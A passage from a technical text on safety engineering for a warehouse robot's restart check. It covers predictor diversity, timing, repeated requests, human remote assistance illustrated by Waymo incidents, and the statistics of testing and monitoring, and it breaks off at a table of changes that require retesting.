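A simple check can also cause many false holds. Chow, Richmond and colleagues argue in *Certified Control* that a conventional monitor for a self-driving car can't be simple enough to verify, intervene only when necessary, and still keep the car safe in a wide range of conditions. A monitor that reacts to a few nearby laser reflections brakes for snowflakes, while one that waits for many misses a motorcycle. Compromise is easier for a stopped warehouse robot, because an unnecessary intervention costs a few euros of delay rather than causing an emergency stop on a motorway.

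Chow and colleagues leave the difficult perception to complex software and use a simple monitor only to check its evidence. The complex software filters out the snow and submits laser points that show a clear path. Each point carries the sensor's digital signature, so the software can't submit fake readings. The monitor checks that the points span the lane and are dense enough. They tried this on a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti as snow.

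Before a restart, the planner could submit points covering the proposed four metres, and the check would block the restart if any part lacked evidence. Such points rule out only obstacles larger than the gaps between them, and a faulty scanner could still produce false readings with valid signatures. Each reading would also need a reliable timestamp, because a signature alone doesn't show that a reading is recent.

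### Choosing a weaker but more different predictor

To find predictors that complement each other, the designer should run all the candidates on the same unsafe cases and, for each pair or triple, count the cases that all its members clear. These counts will be very small at normal thresholds. Temporarily raising the thresholds until each candidate clears about 5% of unsafe cases gives a better first indication of which candidates fail on the same scenes, though the overlap may differ at the normal thresholds.

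The designer then has to test the chosen panel on new cases, because the best result among many is partly luck. Suppose ten candidate predictors form 45 pairs, and each pair's true rate of jointly clearing an unsafe case is 1 in 10,000, twice the budget. In a test on 10,000 unsafe cases, about 17 pairs would jointly clear none of them.

If the first predictor clears 1 in 1,000 unsafe restarts, the second must clear fewer than 5% of the unsafe restarts that the first clears. If the two predictors' errors are unrelated, any second predictor that clears fewer than 5% of all unsafe restarts is good enough, even if it clears almost fifty times as many as the first. One that clears 10% will usually be too weak, because it would have to perform better than its average on the cases that the first predictor misses.

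In the earlier comparison of partners for predictor A, C was five times less accurate than B but cleared only 4% of the unsafe restarts that A cleared, while B cleared 30%. Suppose C also wrongly holds 6% of safe restarts and B wrongly holds 2%. Choosing C over B causes up to eight more false holds per 100 hours and prevents one more false clearance about every 190,000 hours. Preventing each false clearance therefore takes up to about 15,000 extra holds, which cost 76,000 euros at 5 euros per hold. If an injury is valued at 5 million euros, C is the better partner even if only 1 in 50 false clearances injures someone.

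C, the weaker predictor, is a greater risk where A fails completely. If A clears every unsafe restart in a dark corner, the check there depends entirely on A's partner. If the partner still performs normally, the check clears 1 in 1,000 unsafe restarts with B and 1 in 200 with C. But B makes many of the same errors as A, so it is more likely than C to fail in that corner. The designer should test both partners there before choosing between them.

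## Running the check on a working robot

The error rates so far assume that all the predictors judge the same situation once, and that the robot then makes exactly the motion they judged. On a working robot, ordinary software has to enforce these assumptions for every restart request, and people have to deal with the requests the check blocks.

### One snapshot and one motion

Suppose the warehouse robot's predictors run one after another, and only the first can detect a worker who is bending down with her back to the camera. It reads the sensors just before she steps into the robot's path and returns a low risk score. The other two read them after she has stepped in and fail to detect her. All three have cleared the restart, although the first would have blocked it if it had used the same readings as the others.

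To prevent this, the software takes one set of readings, numbers it and the proposed motion, and sends both to every predictor. Each predictor returns its score with both numbers, and the comparison code accepts only scores whose numbers match. If the planner then changes the motion from driving straight on to turning left, the old scores are no longer valid.

The readings in a snapshot are never taken at exactly the same time. *Physical AI* notes that cameras, joint encoders and touch sensors deliver data at different rates and with different delays. Each reading therefore needs its own timestamp, and the snapshot is as old as its oldest reading.

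A drawback of a common snapshot is that a frozen image reaches all the predictors at once. Timestamps don't reveal the fault if the software stamps each image on arrival, because a stuck camera driver can keep delivering the same old image, which then gets a new time. The camera itself should stamp or count its images. The software can also block the restart if two successive images are identical in every pixel, since sensor noise makes such a match practically impossible with a live camera.

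### How long a clearance lasts

People keep moving while the predictors run. Someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers a metre in about 0.6 seconds. If the predictors cover the robot's path plus a one-metre margin on each side, the robot has to start within 0.6 seconds of the oldest reading, or a person who was outside the margin may already be in the path. Suppose the readings are 0.1 seconds old when they reach the predictors, the predictors take 0.2 seconds, and the brakes take 0.15 seconds to release. That leaves less than 0.2 seconds for the start command.

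Nobody can reliably press a button in that time, so if a person gives the start command, the software should run the check when they press it. If the start command comes too late, the stop stays in force and the software makes a new request. The designer should also use the same delay in the calibration cases, because a clearance older than any in the calibration set has no measured error rate.

The clearance covers one motion and should last until the robot stands still again. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, points out that stopping a physical action midway can create risks of its own, and recommends an approved exit for every case in which a robot loses its authorization. For example, a warehouse robot whose clearance ran out while it was passing through a fire door would block the door. Once the robot is moving, the laser scanner and the other safeguards stop it if necessary.

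### When a predictor gives no valid answer

A predictor may crash, answer too late, or receive a scene outside its operating conditions. In all three cases the check has to hold the robot, but the way the code compares scores with the threshold can defeat this rule. When a calculation fails, many programs return "not a number", which makes both "score ≥ threshold" and "score < threshold" false. Code that blocks a restart when the first comparison is true therefore lets a failed predictor pass the check, while code that permits a restart only when the second is true holds the robot.

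The gate in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* has a more detailed rule for missing information. It checks a list of conditions in order, and the first one that applies determines the outcome. The gate rejects a command if it involves a severe hazard that nothing can prevent. It defers the command if critical information is missing or if it's unclear whether a severe hazard can be prevented. The user then answers a question and the analysis runs again. If the gate's library contains no safety conditions for a hazard, the deferral stays in place, whatever the user answers, until somebody adds an entry to the library.

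A restart check also needs to separate failures that a retry can fix from those it can't. If an answer arrives late, the software can try again with a new snapshot. If the aisle is darker than the predictors' certificates allow, retrying won't produce a valid result, so the robot should wait until the light returns or a person takes over.

Two features of the gate would be dangerous in a restart check. First, its last rule authorizes the command whenever no earlier rule applies. A language model lists the hazards, so if it overlooks one, the gate authorizes the command. A restart check should keep the robot stopped by default. Second, the gate asks the user to write the missing library entry, so the person who wants the robot to move sets the safety conditions.

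Holding the robot when a predictor gives an invalid answer adds few false holds, as long as invalid answers are rare. If each of the three predictors fails to answer in time once in 1,000 requests, the share of safe restarts held rises by about 0.3 percentage points, compared with the 6% from ordinary false holds.

### Repeated requests

After a hold, the obvious next step is to ask again, since the worker may have left. If she hasn't, the extra chances of a false clearance add up quickly. Suppose the joint false-clearance rate equals the warehouse budget of 5 in 100,000, the errors vary independently from one look to the next, and the robot asks once a second for ten minutes while somebody is in danger. The probability that it gets at least one clearance is

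1 − (1 − 0.00005)⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 3%.

That is almost 600 times the budget. If every unsafe situation in the warehouse lasted ten minutes, the robot would make a false clearance about once every 1,700 hours instead of once every million. To stay within the budget over 600 looks, the check could wrongly clear at most about 1 in 12 million unsafe snapshots.

The calculation changes if errors persist. A learned predictor normally gives the same score to the same image, and a person lying still in dark clothes looks much the same from one second to the next. Whether the check misses her or detects her at the first look, it will give the same result at every later one. The probability of release is then 5 in 100,000 after 600 looks, the same as after one.

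Real errors lie in between. A shadow or a passing forklift may mislead the predictors for a second or two. The table shows the number of false clearances under four simple rules, per 100,000 unsafe situations that last ten minutes. The middle column assumes that a wrong clearance has a 30% chance of recurring at the next look.

| Rule | Errors independent | 30% recur | Errors persist |
|---|---|---|---|
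| First clearance releases the robot | 3,000 | 2,100 | 5 |
| Two clearances in a row | 0.15 | 630 | 5 |
| Seven clearances in a row | practically 0 | 1.5 | 5 |
| First clearance, but at most three attempts | 15 | 12 | 5 |

Requiring several clearances in a row works very well against brief errors, but even a thousand would not help against a persistent one. The longer errors last, the longer the run must be. Two clearances look ample if errors are independent, but if 30% of errors recur, the risk is more than a hundred times the budget. At one look per second, a run of seven makes a safe restart take about nine seconds on average, provided that false holds vary from look to look.

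A limit on attempts removes less risk, but its guarantee doesn't depend on how the errors are related. With at most three attempts, the probability of a false clearance can't exceed three times the rate for one look, so a designer who calibrates each look to a third of the risk budget stays within it in all three columns. After the third hold, the robot calls a person. This happens for about 1 in 5,000 safe restarts if false holds are independent, but for the full 6% if they persist, because looking again doesn't correct a false hold caused by a permanent reflection on the floor.

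Calibrating on whole episodes avoids having to guess how errors recur. For each unsafe case, the developers record the entire sequence of snapshots that the robot would be allowed to use and run the complete rule on it. If the rule requires two clearances in a row, they take the highest score from any predictor in each pair of successive snapshots, then keep the lowest of these values. The rest of the conformal procedure stays the same. The guarantee then applies to the whole episode, however its errors are related, but the developers need about 20,000 recorded episodes rather than 20,000 snapshots.

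Sequential tests, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, weigh the evidence from each look instead of counting clearances. In the warehouse, a safe situation passes the check 94% of the time and an unsafe one 0.005% of the time, so a clearance is about 18,800 times as likely in a safe situation. A hold is about 17 times as likely in an unsafe one. The test starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 18,800 for each clearance, divides it by 17 for each hold, and releases the robot when the score reaches 20,000. If the looks are independent, the probability that an unsafe situation ever reaches this score is at most 1 in 20,000, however many times the robot repeats the check.

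This property is attractive, but the test fails in two ways on a warehouse floor. If the second image is nearly identical to the first, the test counts the same evidence twice and greatly overstates the certainty of its result. The test also assumes that the situation stays the same. After a minute of justified holds, so much evidence against moving has built up that the robot would stay put long after the worker had left. The software would have to restart the test whenever the scene changed, and each new test adds another chance of error. Requiring a short run of clearances, with a limit on attempts, is cruder but easier to defend. The robot should also try again only when something has changed, for example when the scanner detects that a person has moved away, not just because a second has passed.

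### Separate limits for stopping and restarting

A worker who stands at the edge of the scanner's stop zone can also trigger repeated restart requests. When she shifts her weight and clears the zone, the check passes and the robot moves off, then stops when she shifts back. If this happens every ten seconds, the robot makes 360 restart requests an hour instead of two, and uses up its tolerable risk up to 180 times as fast.

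Control engineers call this chattering. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes how small fluctuations near a safety boundary switch a constraint on and off, which wears out actuators and degrades performance. The usual solution is hysteresis, as in a thermostat that turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. The warehouse robot could stop when somebody comes within 1 metre and request a restart only once that person is 1.5 metres away. If the predictors also monitor the moving robot, they could stop it at a score of 0.10 and permit a restart only below 0.05.

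In *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), a robot that learns by imitating a person uses separate limits for handing over control and taking it back. It hands over control when its situation is unfamiliar or its estimated risk of failing the task is among the highest 1% of those it has encountered. It takes control back only when the risk is below the median and its proposed action is close to what the person is doing.

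The ThriftyDAgger user study suggests what the second limit contributes, because two of the older methods it tested differ mainly in that respect. Ten participants each supervised three simulated robots that had to thread a ring over a cylinder. Under SafeDAgger, participants intervened an average of 22.1 times per session. LazyDAgger, which adds a stricter condition for returning control, reduced this to 10.0 and raised the number of completed tasks from 3.0 to 5.1. The participants' total number of control actions fell only from 234 to 220, so they intervened less often but for longer each time. ThriftyDAgger averaged 7.9 interventions and 9.2 completed tasks.

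Less switching doesn't guarantee better results. In a separate test with human help available, LazyDAgger's robots completed 11 of 20 attempts and SafeDAgger's completed 17 of 20, though this difference could be due to chance. All these figures measure task failures, not injuries.

Simplex architectures apply the same idea to safety. An unverified controller, often a learned one, drives the machine as long as a simpler, verified controller could still recover it. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the recoverable states as those from which the verified controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely. Commonly, the verified controller takes over as soon as the machine is close enough to the edge of this set that it could leave within one time step. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires the system to be safe and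 stable before the unverified controller resumes control.

Jäger and colleagues turn "safe and stable" into a formula. Their delivery robot has to stay within a metre of its path. A quantity V combines its sideways error and its heading error, and c marks the edge of a region in which the verified controller provably pulls the robot back towards the path. The learned controller regains control when

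V ≤ αc,

where α is a number between 0 and 1. Because V grows with the square of the errors, α = 0.25 means that the robot has to come within half the distance to the edge. The robot may leave the learned controller's care anywhere in a much larger recoverable region, so the two limits are far apart.

Jäger and colleagues need no minimum waiting time, because they prove that switching inside the inner region can't destabilise the robot. A restart check can't rely on such a proof because a risk score depends on people, whose movements follow no known equation, whereas V depends only on the robot's position and heading relative to its path. A fixed pause of a few seconds after every stop is therefore a sensible addition to the two limits.

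The designer can create the gap by lowering the restart threshold, which causes some extra false holds but keeps the guarantee on false clearances. Raising the stop limit instead adds no delays, but it lets a moving robot continue in more dangerous situations, which the calibration of the restart check doesn't cover.

### When everyone asks for help at once

Whatever the rules, a person has to resolve some holds. Waymo's driverless taxis show how this can go wrong on a large scale. When a traffic light is dark, the car treats the junction as a four-way stop, but it sometimes asks a remote employee to confirm that it may proceed and waits until someone answers.

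On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. In a filing with California's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) states that its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars began sending far more requests than usual, the answers took longer, and some cars stood waiting for them at dark junctions. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

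Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of Waymo's cars operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more when they could not proceed without outside help, and more than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The count includes stops in ordinary congestion, so it overstates the effect of the confirmation requests. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day.

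*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) shows why a stationary vehicle isn't always safe. A stopped Waymo car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the calls, mostly on hold. The city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. The city concedes that its records can't fully separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut.

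Waymo said the same surge of requests slowed answers both to the cars and on the hotline, according to a hearing summary by the county transportation authority (SFCTA). The two fallbacks failed together because they shared a cause, which is also why predictors fail together.

A warehouse can calculate how a similar evening would affect its own fleet. If fifty robots each have about twelve false holds per 100 hours, they produce six calls an hour. At two minutes per inspection, that is 12 minutes of work an hour, which one person can easily handle. But if the lighting fails throughout the building, every request falls outside the operating conditions. The robots make 100 requests an hour, which would take 200 minutes to inspect, so the queue grows until the light returns. Staffing for the average load is therefore not enough, and the site also needs an alarm for a sudden rise in holds and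 a plan for taking the whole fleet out of service without leaving robots in the aisles and fire exits.

Waymo has since added such an alarm, and it can also mark an area as having no power so that cars there send fewer requests. At a later hearing, a Waymo manager said that cars in a regional outage no longer need to contact remote staff at dark traffic lights (ABC7 News, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). The company says it introduced the confirmations out of caution in its early days and is adapting them to its present scale. That may be justified, since the cars handled most of the dark signals well. But whether the confirmations were necessary depends on how often a remote employee had kept a car from making a mistake, and the overload is not evidence of that.

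### When the person is wrong

The second Waymo case was the opposite failure, in which the answer came but was wrong. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus, and the US road-safety regulator opened an investigation (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*). In December, Waymo recalled its vehicles after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year (The Star, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, 2026).

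On 12 January 2026, another car, a Waymo, came upon a school bus in Austin. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that the bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out, and that the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for it. According to preliminary findings from the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, the car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed the bus before an agent in Michigan answered "No", and the Waymo then drove past while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. The passing vehicle may have misled the agent, but that is speculation until the final report.

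The car had stopped correctly, but then committed a violation because of a person's answer. The same thing can happen in the warehouse if one person can overrule the predictors. The check holds nearly all unsafe restarts and refers them to that person. If he wrongly confirms 1 in 1,000 of them, the overall false-clearance rate is at least about 1 in 1,000, twenty times the budget, however good the predictors are. He also has good reason to expect a false alarm. In 100 hours, one robot sends him about twelve safe restarts and two unsafe ones, so he would be right about 85% of the time if he confirmed them all without looking.

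The robot should therefore restart only if a person confirms that it can and the predictors also agree. The employee reports what is visible, for instance that nobody is within two metres of the robot. "I can't tell" must be a possible answer, and it must lead to a hold. The software then runs the check again on a new snapshot. This also solves the timing problem, because even a correct answer may be a minute old when it arrives.

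Some false holds will remain after this procedure, so the site needs a way to move the robot manually. An operator should stand beside the robot with a clear view and have to hold down a button to keep it moving forward at 0.3 m/s. That person has much better information than a remote employee and can stop the robot by releasing the button. Each manual move should cover one motion and leave a record.

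### Pressure to loosen the check

Managers see every false hold but almost never see a false clearance. For a predictor with the bell-shaped score distributions assumed earlier for choosing thresholds, raising the threshold until the predictor holds only 1% of safe restarts instead of 2% increases its false-clearance rate from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 410. The manager who orders the change sees half the delays disappear on the first day. If the robot relied on this predictor alone and ran day and night, false clearances would occur every 2.4 years instead of every 5.7, and for most of that time the manager would see only the benefit.

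Instead of changing the threshold, staff under this pressure may restart the computer to clear a hold, write a script that repeats the request until it succeeds, or switch off the predictor that blocks most often. Switching off a predictor leaves only two of the three, and the one removed may be the only one that detects the danger. Koopman suspected that similar pressure explained why the Cruise car pulled over after the crash.

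Staff shortages can loosen a risk limit automatically. Hoque and colleagues set the handover limit from the share of time a supervisor is available, and suggest lowering that share at night, when fewer people are on duty. The robot then tolerates more risk. This is reasonable when the risk is a dropped ring, but in a restart check, a staff shortage should keep more robots stopped.

People will probably bypass a check that holds up their work several times a shift, despite threats and prohibitions. It's more promising to find out which predictor causes most of the false holds and why, because a dirty lens or a reflective strip on the floor takes minutes to fix. The approved manual procedure also has to be quicker than the improvised one.

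Somebody has to decide in advance when the automatic restarts must end. Waymo updated its software in November 2025, but by January its cars had committed at least four more school-bus violations, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. The Austin school district had asked the company not to operate while its buses were running. Waymo refused, pointing out that none of the incidents had led to a collision and saying its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. The NTSB is also examining a pass on 25 March, as Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Chen (2026), in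 *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, writes that NHTSA is questioning whether the 2025 recall worked.

Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, asks what criteria a company should use to decide when to stand down if it has proof that its software keeps breaking the rules. The warehouse could base its criterion on the budget, which allows one false clearance in 2.3 years for a fleet of fifty. At that rate, the chance of one in any given month is below 4%, so a single confirmed false clearance in the first month is a good reason to suspend automatic restarts across the fleet until somebody finds the cause.

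## Testing the complete check and keeping its approval valid

Running three predictors on stored images leaves out the comparison code, the snapshot numbers, the time limits and the rule on repeated requests, each of which can let an unsafe restart through. A test of the whole check therefore starts with a stopped robot and a proposed motion, and ends when the check permits the restart or calls a person. Each unsafe situation counts as one case, however many snapshots the robot takes, and the check fails the case if it ever permits the restart.

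Every predictor has to score every case, even after another has blocked it. If the software stops at the first block to save time, the results won't show how much the predictors' errors overlap.

### Sixty thousand cases without a joint clearance

By the 3/n rule, showing that the check meets the warehouse budget of 5 in 100,000 requires about 60,000 independent unsafe cases with no joint false clearances. One joint false clearance raises the requirement to about 95,000 cases, and two raise it to about 126,000. Even a check whose true rate is half the budget has only a 22% chance of completing 60,000 cases without a joint false clearance.

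Smaller tests often produce a clean result whatever the truth is. The table gives the chance of seeing no joint clearance.

| True joint false-clearance rate | 1,000 cases | 10,000 cases | 60,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion (independent errors) | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 20,000 (the budget) | 95% | 61% | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 (identical errors) | 37% | below 0.01% | practically 0 |

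A supplier who reports no joint clearance in 1,000 cases has not shown that the predictors err independently, because three copies of the same predictor would produce that result more than a third of the time.

### Where the unsafe cases come from

One warehouse robot would take about 340 years to make 60,000 unsafe requests, and a fleet of fifty would take seven years. Even large field trials would produce too few unsafe requests. At the warehouse's rates, Negri's planned 30-day pilot would produce about 144, and the six-month trial with 120 robots planned to follow it would produce about 10,500.

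Such trials are still worth running in shadow mode, where the check scores each request but people inspect the area and decide whether the robot can restart. This provides real cases without anyone depending on the check. Testers can also replay recordings of earlier near misses through all the predictors, but these recordings are a biased sample because they omit cases where neither the robot nor any colleague noticed the person in danger.

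Staged trials can include dangers that are rare on the floor. A crew using a dummy and taking five minutes per case could stage 60,000 cases in about 5,000 hours, but many would be near-repeats. For example, the crew might build 600 scenes and record each from 100 positions. A common approximation for the equivalent number of independent cases is the number of recordings divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of recordings per scene and ρ is the correlation between results within a scene. At ρ = 0.1, the 60,000 recordings are equivalent to about 5,500 independent cases.

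A model may also respond to a staged object differently than the crew expects. Bloomfield and colleagues put a panel printed with a picture of a car in front of their golf cart. Their detector often classified the whole panel as a "bed", probably because of the white space around the car, and sometimes identified other equipment in the room as a "fridge". A predictor could likewise block a restart because of a dummy's unusual metal stand, then clear the same restart with a real person in the dummy's place.

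Simulation can produce any number of cases and concentrate on rare ones. In importance sampling, the simulator draws dangerous scenes more often than they occur, and the tester corrects for this with weights:

estimated joint rate = (1/n) Σ [p(x) / q(x)] × c(x).

Here p(x) is how often scene x occurs among real unsafe restarts, q(x) is how often the simulator draws it, and c(x) is 1 if all the predictors clear it and 0 otherwise. Suppose a person is against or beneath the robot in 1 in 50 unsafe restarts, and the predictors jointly clear 1 in 400 of those and none of the others. In 10,000 ordinary draws, the tester would expect an average of 0.5 joint clearances. If half the draws instead show such a person, the tester would expect about twelve, each with a weight of 0.04, and the estimate would be far more precise.

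The method depends on choosing the right dangers to test most heavily. The remaining dangers get only 5,000 draws, so even if those draws show no joint failures, the joint rate there could still be twelve times the budget. The frequencies p(x) are also estimates. If a person is against or beneath the robot in 1 in 20 unsafe restarts instead of 1 in 50, the true joint rate is 2.5 times the estimate.

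The cross-entropy method, a related technique, searches for the hard scenes. It runs a batch of scenes, keeps those that came closest to a joint clearance, adjusts the simulator to generate similar scenes more often, and repeats. Such approaches typically need a validated simulation model, fully specified prior probabilities or detailed failure data, according to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026).

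### Comparing simulated errors with real ones

A simulator can reproduce each predictor's error rate and still produce the wrong rate of shared errors. Its virtual cameras may have clean lenses, which leaves out shared errors caused by dirt. Its artificial textures may also cause all the predictors to err at once when they would not in the real workplace.

To check whether the simulator reproduces the overlap between predictors, the tester can copy 2,000 staged trials into it scene by scene and, as when choosing predictors, temporarily raise the thresholds until each predictor clears about 100 of the real trials. Suppose the second predictor also clears 40 of the first one's 100 in the real trials, but only 10 in the simulated copies. The simulator then understates the overlap fourfold, so a simulated test with no errors is only weak evidence that the complete check stays within its budget.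 Even if the overlaps matched well, that wouldn't show that the simulator reproduces the rarer errors that occur at the normal thresholds.

Tests can also be hard to repeat exactly. Bloomfield and colleagues' simulator ran slightly slower than real time, and its timing varied from test to test, so if a result differed after a software change, they couldn't be sure that the change alone had caused the difference.

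### Deliberate faults

Random scenes will seldom run the code that handles a frozen camera or a late answer, so testers should cause these faults themselves. They should do so with a person in the robot's path, because a hold in front of an empty aisle might have another cause. The faults should include an old image with a new timestamp, a smeared lens, a sensor mounted slightly too high, scores from the wrong snapshot and a score of "not a number". Testers should also force two predictors to clear everything and confirm that the third alone can still hold the robot, then repeat this for each of the others.

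The number of tests needed depends on how common the fault is. Suppose an undetected freeze would show all the predictors an empty aisle, and the feed freezes before 1 in 10,000 requests. To keep undetected freezes to a tenth of the budget, the software has to detect at least 95% of freezes. If it detects all 59 freezes in a varied test set, that supports the 95% detection rate with 95% confidence, provided the test freezes resemble those in service.

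### The limits of testing alone

Two papers from 1993 explain why testing can't demonstrate very low failure rates. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for about 1.14 million years on average before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take about 114 years on average.

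Adding separately written versions doesn't avoid the problem. The system's failure rate depends on the probability that two versions fail together, so someone has to measure that probability directly. Butler and Finelli give an example where each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, they would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If the true rate were once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably still show no joint failures. They conclude that experiments can refute independence but can never confirm it for extremely reliable systems.

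Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar result with Bayesian statistics. If a system has run for some time without failing and the assessor knows nothing else about it, there is an even chance that it will run that long again without failing. An assessor who has only 1,000 hours of testing and wants a median time to failure of a million hours essentially has to believe in that figure before the testing starts.

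The warehouse budget is less extreme, allowing one false clearance per million hours, which Butler and Finelli would class as moderate reliability. They also accept that testing can establish much lower failure rates for systems that act rarely and can be tested quickly. At 0.2 seconds per snapshot, a computer could replay 60,000 snapshots in under four hours, so testing is limited by the supply of realistic cases rather than by computing time. However, no feasible test could confirm the one-in-a-billion joint rate that independent predictors would achieve.

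Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, argue that the limit on what anyone can claim depends on the system and on how much evidence it is practical to collect, and that some readers were wrong to take the 1993 argument as setting a fixed numerical ceiling. Faster computers have since made very long simulated tests possible, but Littlewood and Strigini find that this moves the doubt to the test equipment and the procedure for deciding which answers are correct. They also disagree with practitioners who would abandon probabilities, because the uncertainty remains whether or not anyone quantifies it. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, questions whether safety-critical software needs to be ultra-reliable.

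### Combining tests with other evidence

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference to combine test results with evidence from design and verification. The assessor only needs to state a confidence θ that the failure rate is at most some ambitious goal ε, rather than a complete probability distribution. The method then finds the least favourable distribution that fits this statement.

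For the restart check, let b be the budget. In the worst case, a good check only just meets the goal and a bad one only just exceeds the budget, which makes a clean test as uninformative as possible. After n clean cases, the confidence that the joint rate is within the budget is then

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

If the assessor is initially 90% confident that the joint rate is at most 1 in 100,000, about 19,000 clean cases raise the confidence that the rate is within the budget to 95%. Reaching 95% takes 39,000 clean cases if the initial confidence is 80%, and 74,000 if it is 50%. The last figure is higher than the ordinary test requires because the method makes worst-case assumptions about everything the assessor did not specify.

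The saving therefore depends on where the 90% comes from. Littlewood and Strigini show that an assessor who starts with no opinion about a development method, and sees it succeed in all n attempts, should give the next attempt a probability of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2). To reach 90% this way, the supplier would need eight earlier panels that all met the goal of 1 in 100,000, and each would have needed 300,000 clean cases to show that it did.

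A single joint clearance can also undo this confidence. If the assessor can rule out a joint rate below one in a million, the requirement then rises from 19,000 cases to about 95,000, the same as in the ordinary test. If the assessor can't, no number of further cases restores the confidence, because the original 90% may have depended entirely on the belief that the check never fails.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that a result is conservative only for a particular claim, statistical model and set of observations. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for doubt about whether the tests are independent. They find that if the assessor starts with too little confidence, a growing number of failure-free tests eventually lowers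 that confidence. A long failure-free run would also occur if the later tests merely repeated the first.

### Testing the predictors on what the scanner misses

Counting the laser scanner's protection too is a more promising way to reduce the testing needed. As in the earlier threshold calculation, if the scanner misses at most 1% of unsafe requests, the predictors may jointly clear up to 0.5% of the requests it misses. Showing that both limits hold takes a few thousand cases instead of 60,000, which is few enough to collect or stage without a simulator.

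The predictors may perform worse on unsafe restarts that the scanner missed than on unsafe restarts in general, since a hand below the scanning plane may also be hard for a camera to see. Multiplying the two rates still gives the right result, because the testers measure the predictors' rate only on restarts that the scanner missed.

### Monitoring the check in use

Once the robots restart automatically, staff should regularly label a random sample of clearances as safe or unsafe, without seeing the predictors' scores. They should use footage from a separate overhead camera, because the robot's own images may not show a person who is there. The sample has to be random because unsafe restarts that all the predictors judge safe have low risk scores, so reviewing only the close calls would miss them.

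Labelling a sample of clearances can't confirm that the check meets its budget, because at the permitted rate only about 1 in 1.9 million clearances is unsafe. Even if staff label 200 clearances a week for a year and find no unsafe ones, the joint false-clearance rate could still be 2.7%. The sample is meant to detect a severe failure of the check. If a new blind spot lets through 1 in 10 unsafe restarts, staff should find the first unsafe clearance after about five weeks on average.

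Near misses can give an earlier warning, so whenever a safeguard stops the robot during a motion the check has just cleared, somebody should find out whether the restart was unsafe. Holds are harder to label because, as Salako and Muhammad point out, a safe outcome after an intervention doesn't show that the intervention was needed. The labeller has to reconstruct what would have happened without it.

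The log must record false holds and false clearances separately. Salako and Muhammad show that an assessor who knows only the total number of errors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even with a cautious method. In one of their scenarios, an assessor who learns the type of a single error permanently loses all confidence. If the assessor knows only that an error occurred, further error-free operation can restore that confidence. *CUBICS* (2026) also separates the evidence by situation, because failure rates vary with conditions.

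Each predictor's scores need a separate record. In a fleet of fifty robots, each predictor should block about 500 of the 16,800 weekly requests, with a normal variation of about 45 either way. A larger change calls for an investigation. Detecting slow changes requires comparing current values with those at approval, not just with last week's. In one of Negri's scenarios, new lighting reduces a model's accuracy from 98.2% to 91.7% over three months. If the decline is steady, the slides' limit of a 5% drop would trigger an investigation only after more than two months.

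Placing a dummy in the aisle at the start of each shift tests the sensors as well as the models. Each of the three predictors should block the restart individually, because the complete check could still block it when two of them no longer work.

The disagreement rate is easy to record but hard to interpret. If each predictor wrongly blocks 2% of safe requests, independently of the others, they disagree on about 5.9% of safe requests. Suppose this falls to 3%. A drop in each predictor's false-hold rate to 1% would explain the whole change, but the predictors may have become more lenient rather than more accurate. If their individual rates are still 2%, they now wrongly block the same requests more often. This could happen after two suppliers adopt the same base model, and the larger forest in ARAT may have become more like its partner in the same way. Finding out whether the joint false-clearance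 rate has risen requires labelled unsafe cases, so an unexplained fall in disagreement should prompt a joint test on such cases.

### Changes that require a joint retest

The approval covers one combination of predictors, sensors and site. A change to any of them can cause several predictors to make the same error, even if the changed part passes its own test.

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
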